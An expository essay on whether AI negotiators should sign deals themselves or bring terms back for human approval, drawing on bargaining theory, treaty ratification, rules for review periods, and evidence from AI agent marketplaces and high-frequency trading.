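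Suppose two countries have 100 to divide and would normally split it evenly. If one country's parliament will reject anything below 60, and the other side believes this, the country gets 60 and its partner gets 40. The partner may then want a strict parliament too. If that parliament rejects anything below 55, the two demands add up to 115 and there is no agreement, which leaves both countries worse off than the even split would have.

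Even one strict parliament can leave its country worse off if nobody knows exactly what it will accept. A country might be sure of getting 50 without a parliamentary veto and be able to hold out for 60 with one, but get nothing if parliament rejects the agreement. The veto then helps on average only if parliament approves more than five times out of six.

American negotiators used the threat of Senate rejection in the Panama Canal talks. According to Putnam, the Secretary of State repeatedly told the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Carter warned that further concessions would put ratification at risk. Such warnings are easy to make, whether or not they are true. One experienced British diplomat called complaining about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation".

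A strict legislature can also make other countries reluctant to negotiate. During an earlier round of trade talks, American negotiators promised to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to approve the change. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the negotiators meant to keep their promise but couldn't get it approved. In 1974 a new trade law guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future agreements, partly to reassure America's partners. Congress still had to approve the agreements, but it had less freedom to change them.

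### Testing the argument about leverage

Economists and political scientists have since used mathematical models to study when a ratification requirement helps. Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, studied a group that sends an agent to bargain for it. By requiring more than a simple majority for approval, the group may get a larger share, but a minority can then block an agreement that would have benefited the group. In their model in *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo also found that requiring a larger majority raises the group's total share and makes the division within the group more equal.

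The ratifier's views matter too. According to Koenig and Slapin (2004), Milner and Rosendorff showed in a 1997 model that a hawkish legislature can help a government get what it wants abroad, but that once the two are too far apart, the agreement begins to reflect what the legislature wants instead. Similarly, an official who keeps a veto to strengthen an AI negotiator could end up with an agreement that serves the people holding the veto, if they have aims of their own.

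Most early models gave only one side a ratifier. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, gave one to each. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the first side gets a better deal than it would if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. But when the parties lack information about each other, the reverse can happen. They may also reach agreement late and both end up worse off than if neither had needed ratification.

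Patience can make a ratifier more powerful. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, modelled two negotiators who take turns making offers, with a ratifier who can reject an agreement in the hope of a better one later. Everyone prefers an agreement to none, and prefers an agreement now to the same one later. In one version, the negotiators divide a sum of money and the ratifier receives a small part of one negotiator's share. The ratifier improves that negotiator's position only if the ratifier is the more patient of the two.

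A patient ratifier can greatly increase a negotiator's share. Suppose each negotiator values an agreement in the next round at 90 per cent of the same agreement today. Under Humphreys's formulas, a negotiator with no ratifier gets about 47 out of 100 when the other side makes the first offer. If the negotiator has a ratifier who values an agreement in the next round at 99 per cent, the share rises to about 91. The other side effectively has to bargain with the ratifier, who loses very little by waiting.

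This makes impatience a disadvantage. An AI trying to finish tonight is in a weak position against a parliament that would be almost as happy to finish next month. But the model has only two sides, so no third party can take the deal while the parliament waits. If a faster rival were available, the parliament's country could lose the whole deal by waiting.

A ratifier doesn't always help, either. In Humphreys's model, a ratifier who gets nothing from either side's offers has no reason to reject them, so the negotiators can ignore the ratifier completely. A ratifier can also make both sides worse off. In one example, two impatient negotiators disagree about one issue and agree about a second, but the ratifier wants the opposite on the second. One negotiator gives way on the second issue to win approval, which lowers the negotiators' payoffs from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7.

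Real negotiations support the theory much less than these models might suggest. Hug and Koenig (2002) remark that the case studies in a 1993 collection, which Putnam helped to edit, gave hardly any general support to the simple version of his argument. A government would be unwise to accept a month's delay just because it expected better terms.

### Using a mandate instead

A principal can also get much of this leverage without any delay. Schelling's company buyer doesn't have to take finished terms back to the board, because the board has already set his limit and he can sign as soon as the seller accepts $16,000. An AI with the same instructions would have a bounded mandate. The board's slowness helps the buyer only because it stops anyone from raising the limit during the negotiation.

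Economists study this as strategic delegation, which means choosing an agent's instructions or rewards partly for their effect on other people. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that principals whose agents have publicly visible contracts can reach cooperative outcomes that they could not reach by acting for themselves. But *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) showed that in simple cases the power to commit disappears if the contracts are secret.

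Suppose the buyer in the house sale claims that his AI can't pay more than $16,000, but the seller can't see the AI's instructions. The buyer would rather pay $18,000 than lose a house he values at $20,000, so he has a reason to secretly give the AI a higher limit. The seller knows this, so has no reason to believe him.

This is consistent with Liu's finding that AI negotiators lose money when they reveal their limits, because that finding concerns a different kind of limit. If a bicycle's owner would accept $120 and the AI reveals this, a buyer will offer $120. But if the owner publicly instructs the AI to refuse anything below $150, and can't change the instruction, a buyer who wants the bicycle has to pay $150. The owner loses the sale if nobody will pay that much.

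Making such an instruction believable could be hard. If the AI firmly refuses, the buyer can call the owner, who may lower the limit rather than lose the sale. Schelling noticed the same problem with the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third person a small sum to cancel it. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* models commitments that might not hold. As both sides' power to commit approaches zero, the result approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution.

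A government could make its AI's mandate more believable by publishing the limits in a law that takes months to change, while letting the AI immediately sign agreements within them. It could also publish the code that enforces the limits, although other governments would need to check that the AI was running that code. The danger, as with two strict parliaments, is that two governments publish incompatible limits at the same time and are stuck until one changes its law. Schelling described a similar accident between people bargaining by post, when each signs a final offer before the other's letter arrives.

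A mandate can also rule out agreements that people would have accepted. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, A and B.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | No agreement | B |
| 45% | B | No agreement | A |
| 10% | B | A | No agreement |

If the voters choose between agreements A and B before the talks, B wins by 55 per cent to 45. If they then instruct their negotiator to accept only B, and the other country will accept only A, the talks fail. But the voters would have approved A by 55 per cent to 45 if the negotiator had brought it back for a vote, because the alternative would then have been no agreement. They could avoid this failure by permitting both A and B, but only if they had thought of both in advance.

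For this reason, a mandate works best when the principal can describe acceptable terms beforehand. A price limit is enough for a house or a bicycle, but acceptable terms for a value merger are harder to specify. A government might instruct its AI to reject any merger that gives the government's aims a weight below 40 per cent. Both formulas in the paperclip example would satisfy that instruction, though one of them leaves the weaker side with nothing. Someone who reads the finished formula at least has a chance to notice this.

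## The case that the delay can be written into the agreement

A government can review the finished terms without slowing down the bargaining. Two AI negotiators can settle everything in twenty minutes, including what each side may do during the review, and then give the text to both governments. If the rules for that period are good, the slower government could take a month to review the text without giving its rival a head start.

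*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI delegates that bring back a proposed deal instead of a signed one. Each person tells their delegate what they want. The delegates bargain through a neutral mediator, which can hear each side's secrets without passing them on, and return with a proposal and an explanation of why it would be hard to get more. A delegate also checks with its principal during the talks if an important question arises and it isn't confident it knows their view. These check-ins only work if the delegate can tell when it is unsure, and Liu's models sometimes accepted offers they should have referred to their principals. A principal who reads the whole proposal at the end may catch a question the delegate should have asked.

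Forethought thinks that people can already experiment with such delegates on small matters, like where to set an office thermostat, but that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today.

### Rules for the wait

The simplest rule is conditional entry into force, under which the agreement binds neither side until both principals have approved it. In the disputed strait, the power that can sign tonight would not be bound by an offer that its rival can still reject.

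The AI negotiators can write an equal waiting period into the treaty. Each government gets, say, 30 days to decide, and both announce their decisions on the last day, so neither can wait to see how the other votes. A government that could approve the treaty sooner gains nothing by finishing early, and might as well use the time to look for its own AI's mistakes.

With a veto window, the treaty takes effect on day 30 unless somebody cancels it, so a busy parliament can't hold it up and the faster power can trust the promise more. Veto windows also prevent a backlog when a company's AI finishes more contracts than its staff can read. But the unread contracts take effect too, so veto windows suit small contracts better than treaties.

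None of these rules stops the faster power from moving its ships during the month. The parties need a standstill to prevent that, and it can cover ships, bases and anything else that would change their bargaining positions.

The parties can still lose a lot by waiting if the benefits of a treaty shrink with time. The two powers might therefore start with steps they can reverse, such as keeping their warships ten kilometres apart, and scrap ships only after both parliaments have voted. Two AIs planning a value merger could similarly stop hostile acts and share some computing power at once, but build their common successor only after approval.

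Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. Unlike moving a ship, revealing a secret to a rival can't be undone. A concession may also make it easier for the rival to demand another. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it didn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. Small steps are safer. In a model by Powell (2006), fighting becomes certain only if a single concession causes a large jump in one side's chance of winning a war. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points.

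Another danger is that small steps accumulate. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post about how AIs might end rivalry between great powers, predicts that small early agreements will grow into comprehensive and permanent ones, perhaps very quickly by human standards. A parliament might then find that many steps, each reversible, had together left it with nothing to decide. The rules for the wait should therefore limit both the size of each step and the total that the AIs can do before approval.

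The remaining two rules cover partners who change their minds. Exclusivity bars both sides from making a competing deal with anyone else during the wait. A withdrawal fee requires a side that withdraws to pay the other.

| Rule | Danger it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional entry into force | One side has obligations while the other is free | Either side can walk away |
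| Equal waiting period | The faster side gains by finishing early | Both sides lose whatever the delay costs |
| Veto window | A busy principal holds up the agreement | Bad terms take effect because nobody read them |
| Standstill | One side uses the month to strengthen its position | A side cheats, or events change the situation |
| Reversible steps first | The benefits shrink during the wait | A step turns out to be hard to undo |
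| Exclusivity | A partner leaves for someone who can sign at once | Outsiders make deals with each other |
| Withdrawal fee | One side pays for the other's change of mind | Reviewers approve bad terms to avoid the fee |

### Paying for the right to say no

Suppose company A can sign a contract tonight, but company B needs a month. A has another offer worth 20, which will lapse while B decides. If B walks away with probability 0.2, and A then gets nothing, A's expected loss from giving up the other offer is

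0.2 × 20 = 4.

For a month, B can accept or reject the contract depending on what happens, while A bears the cost. Traders call this a free option. If B must pay A a fee of 20 when it withdraws, A receives an average of 4, which exactly covers its loss.

The fee also makes A willing to wait for a less valuable contract. If the contract is worth *V* to A, waiting without a fee is worth 0.8*V*, which beats the other offer only if *V* is above 25. With the fee, waiting is worth 0.8*V* + 4, which beats the other offer if *V* is above 20. A would therefore wait for a contract worth 23 only if there is a fee.

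But the fee can lead B to approve a contract it knows is bad. Suppose B's committee finds a mistake that makes the contract cost B 15. Withdrawing would cost 20, so B does better by approving it. B could instead pay A 4 on the first night and keep the right to withdraw for free. A would get the same amount on average, and B's committee could reject the contract if it found any mistake.

A payment in advance does not discourage B from leaving for other reasons. If a third company offers B terms that are better by 5, B will take them, whereas a withdrawal fee of 20 would have kept it from leaving. B would then withdraw more than one time in five, so a payment of 4 would be too little. Payment in advance is therefore better when the main worry is a mistake in the text, and a withdrawal fee is better when the main worry is that B will keep looking for other partners.

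The companies could combine the two by waiving the fee if B leaves because of a serious mistake. Somebody would have to decide whether the mistake was real. Forethought proposes neutral AI adjudicators that would investigate such disputes cheaply and release money from escrow, a deposit held by a third party. The deposit is useful because a company that has walked away may also refuse to pay. The loser could pay for a new review, human auditors or, eventually, a court hearing. Forethought acknowledges that current systems can't handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world, and that people will need a lot of confidence in an adjudicator before they let it decide anything important.

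### Why the faster party might agree

A party that can sign tonight will accept these rules only if the agreement, including the wait, beats its best alternative. This condition is easy to meet when two powers can only deal with each other, since the alternative is no treaty. *Freeing Thucydides* similarly argues that leaders who don't fully trust AI need an agreement that is better than a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind within months, not a perfect one.

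When there are other partners, the slower party has to offer something extra, such as better terms or paying the fee. Its promise might also last longer because people have approved it. Suppose an agreement brings in 10 a year and has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year. It lasts about ten years on average and brings in 100. If approval reduces the yearly chance to 5 per cent, the agreement lasts about twenty years and brings in 200. Even if the slower party approves only four out of five such agreements, its offer is worth 160 on average, and losing the first month's income makes little difference.

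Some evidence for this comes from American diplomacy. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, last longer than agreements that presidents conclude without it. Nyarko attributes the difference to how politically difficult it is to get the Senate's consent, because a president who is willing to seek it anyway signals a stronger commitment to the other country.

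However, Koremenos (2019) disputes that how long an agreement lasts shows how seriously the parties meant it. Two governments might be serious about a five-year limit on warships and still let it expire on schedule. Nyarko's comparison is also partly between harder and easier approval, because Congress approves some of the agreements that don't go through the Senate procedure. It doesn't show how long an agreement would last if no human had approved it.

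*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that rivals could also make their promises durable by giving control of their weapons to an AI that would reliably follow fixed rules and enforce the agreement. If that worked, ratification would add less, because neither side could break its promise. But people would still have to agree to hand over the weapons, and a government that had never approved the arrangement would have more reason to look for a way out while it still could. The post argues that humans needn't be involved in the details if they trust the AIs, which leaves room for a vote on the result.

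### Outsiders don't have to wait

An agreement between two parties can't make anybody else wait. How much this matters depends on who controls the thing they are bargaining over.

A carmaker can sign a contract tonight for a batch of batteries that a supplier owns, subject to approval by the carmaker's purchasing committee. For a fee, the supplier promises not to sell the batch to anyone else for a month. If the supplier keeps its word, the 65 per cent chance of losing the batch falls to zero, however fast the carmaker's ten rivals are. The carmaker then only has to decide whether the month is worth the fee.

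Exclusivity doesn't help when an outsider can take what the parties are negotiating over without the consent of either. If two mining companies agree to spend a month reviewing their plans for an unclaimed piece of seabed, a third could claim it in the meantime. To prevent this, everyone who could make a claim has to follow the same timetable, as in proposals to make financial markets process orders in batches. A few companies can't bind everyone else to a timetable without help from a regulator.

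Mergers between powers are harder because the danger is that outsiders will merge with each other. Suppose again that there are four equally strong powers, and one fast power chooses to merge with the slow one. The other two can merge tonight, and exclusivity won't stop them. But the slow power and its partner could immediately form a temporary alliance, so the new bloc would face two allies instead of two isolated powers. If the slow power's parliament approves the merger a month later, the two blocs will be equally strong. If it rejects the merger, the alliance could continue for another six months while the two allies look for better terms.

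The alliance removes much, but not all, of the danger. The slow power's government can join an alliance at once only if it has permission, and an alliance of two armies may fight less well than a single merged power. The fast partner could still end up alone, and a fee big enough to make up for that might be more than any country could pay.

### Checking that nobody cheats

A standstill doesn't help much if one side can secretly break it. Companies that deal with each other every year have a reason to keep their agreements, because cheating once can lose them later business. That deterrent may not work between rival powers, because a power destroyed by the other's cheating can't respond by refusing to cooperate later. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

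Each power therefore needs to see what the other is doing. Alexandre Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that peace always holds when countries can see each other's military investments perfectly, because a country won't start a big arms programme if it knows that doing so would provoke an attack. Preventive war over such a programme requires some uncertainty about whether it exists.

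Forethought proposes a way to check without revealing every secret. Two organisations would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor would look through one organisation's confidential data, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, tell both sides its conclusions and whether it had had good access, and then delete the data. A navy could use this to show that it hadn't sent new orders to its ships without revealing where its submarines were. Forethought considers this technically difficult, especially because the auditor has to be very reliable. A dishonest government might give the auditor fake records, so one of the prototypes Forethought suggests is a system that tries to tell whether its environment is real or counterfeit.

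*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to prevent breaches instead of looking for them afterwards. Countries would design their AI agents to carry out instructions except those that would breach a particular treaty. If that treaty were a standstill, an AI running a shipyard would refuse to launch a new warship during the wait. Each side would still have to check that the other was using these agents and that people weren't launching ships without them.

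Even imperfect checking can deter cheating. Suppose the strait treaty is worth 20 to a power, which could gain another 5 by secretly moving ships during the month but would lose both if the other side found out. Successful cheating is worth 25, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. If the secret advantage were worth 60, the other side would need at least a 75 per cent chance of discovering the cheating to deter it. A standstill is therefore easiest to enforce when a month of cheating would gain little.

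AI development may be the hardest thing to freeze. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a halt that relies on tracking AI chips and checking what people use them for. A month-long standstill could use the same methods. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would work technically with today's AI, but they say the political will for it doesn't exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. A better algorithm, for example, might let one side make a lot of progress with the chips it was still allowed to use.

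### Who can sign the waiting rules

If an AI negotiator can't bind its government without ratification, it can't bind it to a standstill either. Parliament would need a month to approve a standstill meant to cover the month before ratification, and the faster power could move its ships in the meantime.

Parliament can avoid this by approving the rules before the talks begin. It might pass a law that lets the AI agree to a standstill and exclusivity for up to 30 days and put down a deposit of up to 20. This bounded mandate is much easier to write than one for a value merger, because the rules are short and can be the same every time. Rival governments could also agree on a standard set of rules in advance, so that their AIs would only have to fill in the dates.

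Even so, the law would have to cover more than a single negotiation. An AI that could promise a fee of 20 in each of ten talks might owe 200. A hostile power could propose one treaty after another just to keep its rival's fleet in port. Parliament could limit the total fees and the number of standstill days in a year, and a check in ordinary code could enforce those limits, as in Liu's experiment.

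The parties also have to decide who runs the mediator, the auditor and the adjudicator. One reader of Forethought's proposals asked who would control the systems in which AIs settle and record their agreements, since power would concentrate there. A company that ran the adjudicator for thousands of contracts could favour its friends in ways that are hard to notice. Principals therefore need to approve the people and software that manage the delay, as well as the rules.

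### When the balance of power shifts

Suppose two powers agree to merge and give the stronger one 60 per cent, because it would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Before either parliament votes, that chance rises to 65 per cent, so the stronger power's parliament has a reason to reject the agreement and ask for 65 per cent. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the weaker power can expect only 28 per cent from fighting (0.35 × 0.8), so it would probably accept 35 per cent, 5 points less than it would have received without the delay.

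This can happen without anyone being dishonest or mistaken. Fearon showed that even when both sides understand each other perfectly, a rising power can have trouble making a deal because it can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. The declining power may start a war while its chances are still good, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack, because it may fear the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

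Powell worked out how large the shift has to be. For patient countries, the declining power is sure to prefer fighting now if

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *D* is the increase in the rising power's chance of winning and *d* is the share of everything that war would destroy. The left side is what the declining power gains by fighting before the shift, and the right side is the cost of fighting. When the odds move from 60/40 to 65/35, *D* is 0.05, and the condition holds only if war would destroy less than about 4.8 per cent. If war would destroy a fifth, the odds would have to move past 85/15. In this example the weaker power would therefore put up with worse terms.

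Even a five-point shift in a month would be unusual. If each power's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, the stronger one would have to grow by about 24 per cent while the other stayed the same. To reach 85/15, it would have to become almost four times as strong. Ordinary economic growth is far too slow for this, but advanced AI might change that. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's argument to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one country develops superintelligence. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that faster change makes it harder for rivals to trust each other's promises, but adds that higher stakes give them more reason to negotiate. One reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that the fear of losing might become intolerable and lead to war before the rivals reached an agreement.

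Signing tonight doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the two powers signed an ordinary treaty without human approval, the stronger one could still break it a month later and demand 65. Signing quickly helps only if they can also carry out the agreement before the balance shifts, in a way that neither can undo. A value merger might meet that condition, so waiting for approval is most dangerous there, but a mistake would also be hardest to correct.

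The AIs could instead fix the weights at signature, so that each parliament can only accept or reject the 60/40 split. Neither power could then increase its share under the agreement by building ships during the month. But the stronger power's parliament could still reject the agreement and hope for 65 in the next one. A withdrawal fee of more than 5 would remove this temptation, as long as the stronger power deposited the money beforehand. Like other withdrawal fees, it would also discourage parliament from rejecting bad terms.

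The weights could instead follow each side's measured strength on the day of approval. The stronger power would no longer have a reason to reopen the terms, but both powers would have a reason to build as many ships as possible before that day. Fixed weights are therefore better if the parties can't enforce a standstill. If they can, weights that change might work, because most of any remaining shift would come from events that neither side had planned.

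The weaker power could also try to make new demands pointless. In Fearon's model, it would lose no bargaining power if it could commit to fighting later instead of accepting worse terms. A slow parliament might provide a milder form of this commitment. If the law requires another month of debate for any new split, the stronger power risks a long delay for an extra 5 that it may not get. But if it is still growing stronger, it might be happy to wait.

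Finally, the powers could bargain over whatever is causing the shift. Fearon points out that a rising power may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because this can save it from an attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows, in a model where both sides have complete information, that shifts in power never lead to war if countries can negotiate over the sources of their power. Demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes are examples of such bargains. During a month's review, the stronger power could keep its new warships in a harbour that both sides guard. Rivals could similarly hold an AI model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) in joint custody. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests this as one way for AIs to make agreements trustworthy.

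This requires both powers to know where the new strength is coming from. They can lock up ships and perhaps computer chips, but not a new idea that one side's researchers have kept secret. If both powers expected discoveries that could change the odds within a month, they would have a good reason to cut the review to a few days.

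## Whether the faster party gets the deal: evidence from automated markets

The case for speed depends on how often the first party to answer gets the deal. Researchers have measured this in a simulated market where AI agents buy and sell, and on a stock exchange where computers compete over millionths of a second.

### A simulated market run by AI agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which AI agents buy meals and building work from other AI agents. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory and messages restaurants, whose agents answer questions and propose orders with items and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it, without a human seeing the order first. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses,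 all invented.

A chart in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a post about the experiment, shows how often each model, acting for a customer, accepted the first, second or third proposal it received.

| Customer's agent | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
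| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 was the least hasty. When hiring contractors, it accepted the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third proposal 13.3 per cent of the time.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that response speed has a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. But their figure compares first proposals with third ones, so it measures the advantage of arriving early without comparing it to the advantage of being cheaper or better. To show that speed beats quality, they would have needed to send a poor offer early and a good one late, and count how often the agent took the poor one. They used three identical businesses in a separate test of whether agents prefer businesses at the top of the search results, but they don't say whether the businesses were also identical in the test of proposal order. If they were, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer.

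The exact size of the advantage is also uncertain. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each model probably made only about 15 choices. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 14 first proposals and one third proposal, a ratio of 14. If it had accepted one more third proposal instead of a first, the ratio would have been 6.5. The general pattern is harder to dismiss, because it appears in models from several companies.

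### Why the first offer won

Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $12 after one second, and another offers the same meal for $9 after five. If both offers stay open all evening, an agent that takes the $12 meal overpays by $3. Its owner can prevent this by telling it to wait, which removes the faster restaurant's advantage. But if the faster restaurant has only one table left and other customers are asking for it, the owner could lose the meal by waiting, and better instructions can't fix the shortage of tables.

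Bansal and colleagues report no scarcity of this kind. They think the agents took the first acceptable offer without really comparing it with others. If so, the advantage of speed would come mostly from a bias in the buyer. Sellers would still have a reason to reply quickly while the bias lasted. Microsoft warns that the bias could push businesses to compete on response speed instead of the quality of what they sell.

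It is less clear how much the bias harms customers. Customers did worse when the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100. For those with Claude Sonnet 4 as their agent, the total value of their purchases minus the prices fell by 65.4 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more options contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers early and accept them. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o accepted the first proposal every time and the total for its customers fell by only 4.3 per cent.

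GPT-4o behaves differently when it can see all its options at once. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed it pairs of headphones and varied their prices and sales claims. It chose the first-listed pair in 56.3 per cent of trials. For models that were highly sensitive to price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price, so a seller listed second could offset it with a small discount. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the gap between 56 and 100 per cent suggests that GPT-4o's main fault in the simulated market was failing to wait.

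Evidence about 2026 models is indirect. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4, to choose between real New York hotels, then asked again with the order reversed. Five small or weak models chose the first-listed hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time. The other 23 models' choices depended more on the hotels themselves, although one still chose the first about 81 per cent of the time. Stronger models therefore seem fairly resistant to list order. But Kireyev showed them every hotel at once, so a model could pass this test and still accept an offer before a better one arrived. Repeating the Magentic Marketplace test on current models, with the cheaper proposal arriving a few seconds late, could show whether they do this.

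A seller that requires ratification wouldn't necessarily lose out, even if the first-offer bias is strong, because its AI could send a proposal within a second and mark it as subject to approval. Payment completed the deal in the simulated market, so there were no such proposals, and the experiment can't show how often agents would accept them. It only shows the danger of waiting for approval before making an offer.

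A buyer who insists on approving each deal might even do better than one who doesn't. If the agent has to wait until its owner looks at the offers in the evening, the offer for the $9 meal will have arrived by then. The buyer loses nothing by waiting as long as the offers stay open, and the wait removes the reward for answering four seconds earlier.

An AI may also gain by making the first offer, which it can do without the authority to conclude a deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports experiments in which the average price of a camera was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a simulated market influenced later offers from both sides. A company could let its AI make the first offer within seconds and still take a month to approve the final terms.

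### Bargaining with many sellers at once

A company can also copy its AI negotiator and talk to many sellers at the same time. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, worked out how many conversations are worth having. In their mathematical model, a buyer needs one item before a deadline and has time for a single round of negotiations. It opens *m* conversations together and gives each the same maximum price. If each seller accepts with probability *q*, the chance of getting the item is

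1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

The buyer can expect *mq* acceptances. It needs only one, and any extra acceptance harms it, for example through a cancellation fee or the loss of a seller's goodwill.

One of their examples has 20 sellers whose lowest acceptable prices vary widely around an average of 100. The item is worth 140 to the buyer, and failing to get it costs 20. Each conversation costs 1 and each surplus acceptance costs 5. A buyer with one conversation makes an average profit of 9. The best plan is to hold 14 conversations, which raises the average profit to 51.9. The buyer can then offer each seller at most about 58. Each seller has only a 15 per cent chance of accepting that price, but the buyer gets the item about 90 per cent of the time.

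At that price, a fifteenth conversation would lower the average profit. It would help only if the first 14 had failed, so it would bring in about 1.6 on average, but it would cost 1 to run and about 0.8 in expected cancellations. Higher cancellation costs further reduce the most profitable number of conversations. In a similar market, raising the cost of each surplus acceptance from nothing to 20 cuts that number from 15 to 9.

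The gains also shrink if the sellers' prices rise and fall together, perhaps because they all depend on the same mine. When this correlation is strong, the average profit from the 14-conversation plan falls from 51.9 to 4.2. The buyer's best plan is then to hold only four conversations and offer a higher price, which raises its profit to 16.9. Xu and Zhu didn't run any language models, so real negotiators could do better or worse than these figures.

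Speed conflicts with giving every copy of the AI full authority to bind the company. With 14 conversations, at least two sellers accept in about 65 per cent of cases, so the company would often buy the same thing twice. Xu and Zhu's design therefore lets the copies negotiate while separate software completes at most one purchase. Because this check can be almost instant, the risk of duplicate purchases is a reason to keep authority in one place but doesn't require a human to exercise it.

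Parallel conversations may also help a slow buyer. In the earlier example, a carmaker with ten rivals had a 65 per cent chance of losing a batch of batteries while its committee spent a month reviewing the deal. Suppose its AI brings the committee provisional terms from five suppliers. If each has the same 65 per cent chance of selling its batch to someone else, and those sales are independent, the chance that at least one batch is still available after a month is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88 per cent. The carmaker would do worse if one rival bought from all five suppliers, and the suppliers might charge it for keeping them waiting.

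### Races on the stock exchange

The best measurements of a speed race come from high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied 43 days of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary trading records, these messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel an offer, so the researchers could see who lost. They counted an event as a race when several firms tried to act on the same quoted price at almost the same moment and at least one was too late.

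A typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20 per cent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

Each race was worth only about half the smallest amount by which the price could change, but there were so many races that Aquilina and his colleagues estimated the total at around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Dealers who lose money in races charge everyone slightly more to trade, so ordinary investors bear much of the cost.

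Those investors pay about 0.005 per cent of the amount traded, or 50p on £10,000. A pension fund can spend three weeks deciding whether to buy a share and still get it at this small cost, because there is nearly always another seller. A firm that makes its living by winning races couldn't survive a delay of even a thousandth of a second. The London figures therefore support the claim that first movers win, but they don't show that slow parties in general lose much.

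### Removing the reward for being first

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the speed races on exchange rules. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so being slightly faster is always rewarded. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and processes them together at a single price.

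Suppose a dealer is offering a share for £10.01 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.10. Five fast firms try to buy it at the old price while the dealer tries to cancel the offer. If one of the buyers gets in first, it makes 9p at the dealer's expense. If all six are equally fast, the dealer loses five times out of six. All six therefore have a reason to buy faster equipment, even though the same share changes hands whichever buyer wins.

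In a batch auction, all six messages will usually arrive in the same tenth of a second, so the dealer can cancel the offer even if its message arrives last. If someone else has left a share on sale at the old price, the five firms have to outbid each other for it, and most of the 9p goes to the seller. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only when the news comes so late in that interval that its order catches the batch and the others miss it. A tenth of a second contains 100,000 microseconds, so this happens about once in 1,000 times.

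The same arithmetic gives the batch length needed to protect a purchasing committee. Suppose a carmaker needs a month longer than its rivals to authorise a bid, and new reasons to buy batteries arise at random times. If the supplier holds one auction a year, the carmaker would miss the next one because of the extra month about 8 per cent of the time (1/12). With an auction every three months, that rises to 33 per cent. In the original example of lost and bad deals, approval was better as long as the lapse risk was below about 12 per cent, so yearly auctions would protect the committee but quarterly ones would not. Waiting a year for batteries would be expensive for everyone, though, including the supplier. A committee that knows the auction dates and its likely needs could avoid much of the problem by authorising its bids in advance.

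Aldrich and López Vargas (2020), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, had people trade in a laboratory market where they could pay for faster connections. The traders spent less on speed and trading was cheaper under batch auctions than when the market processed orders continuously.

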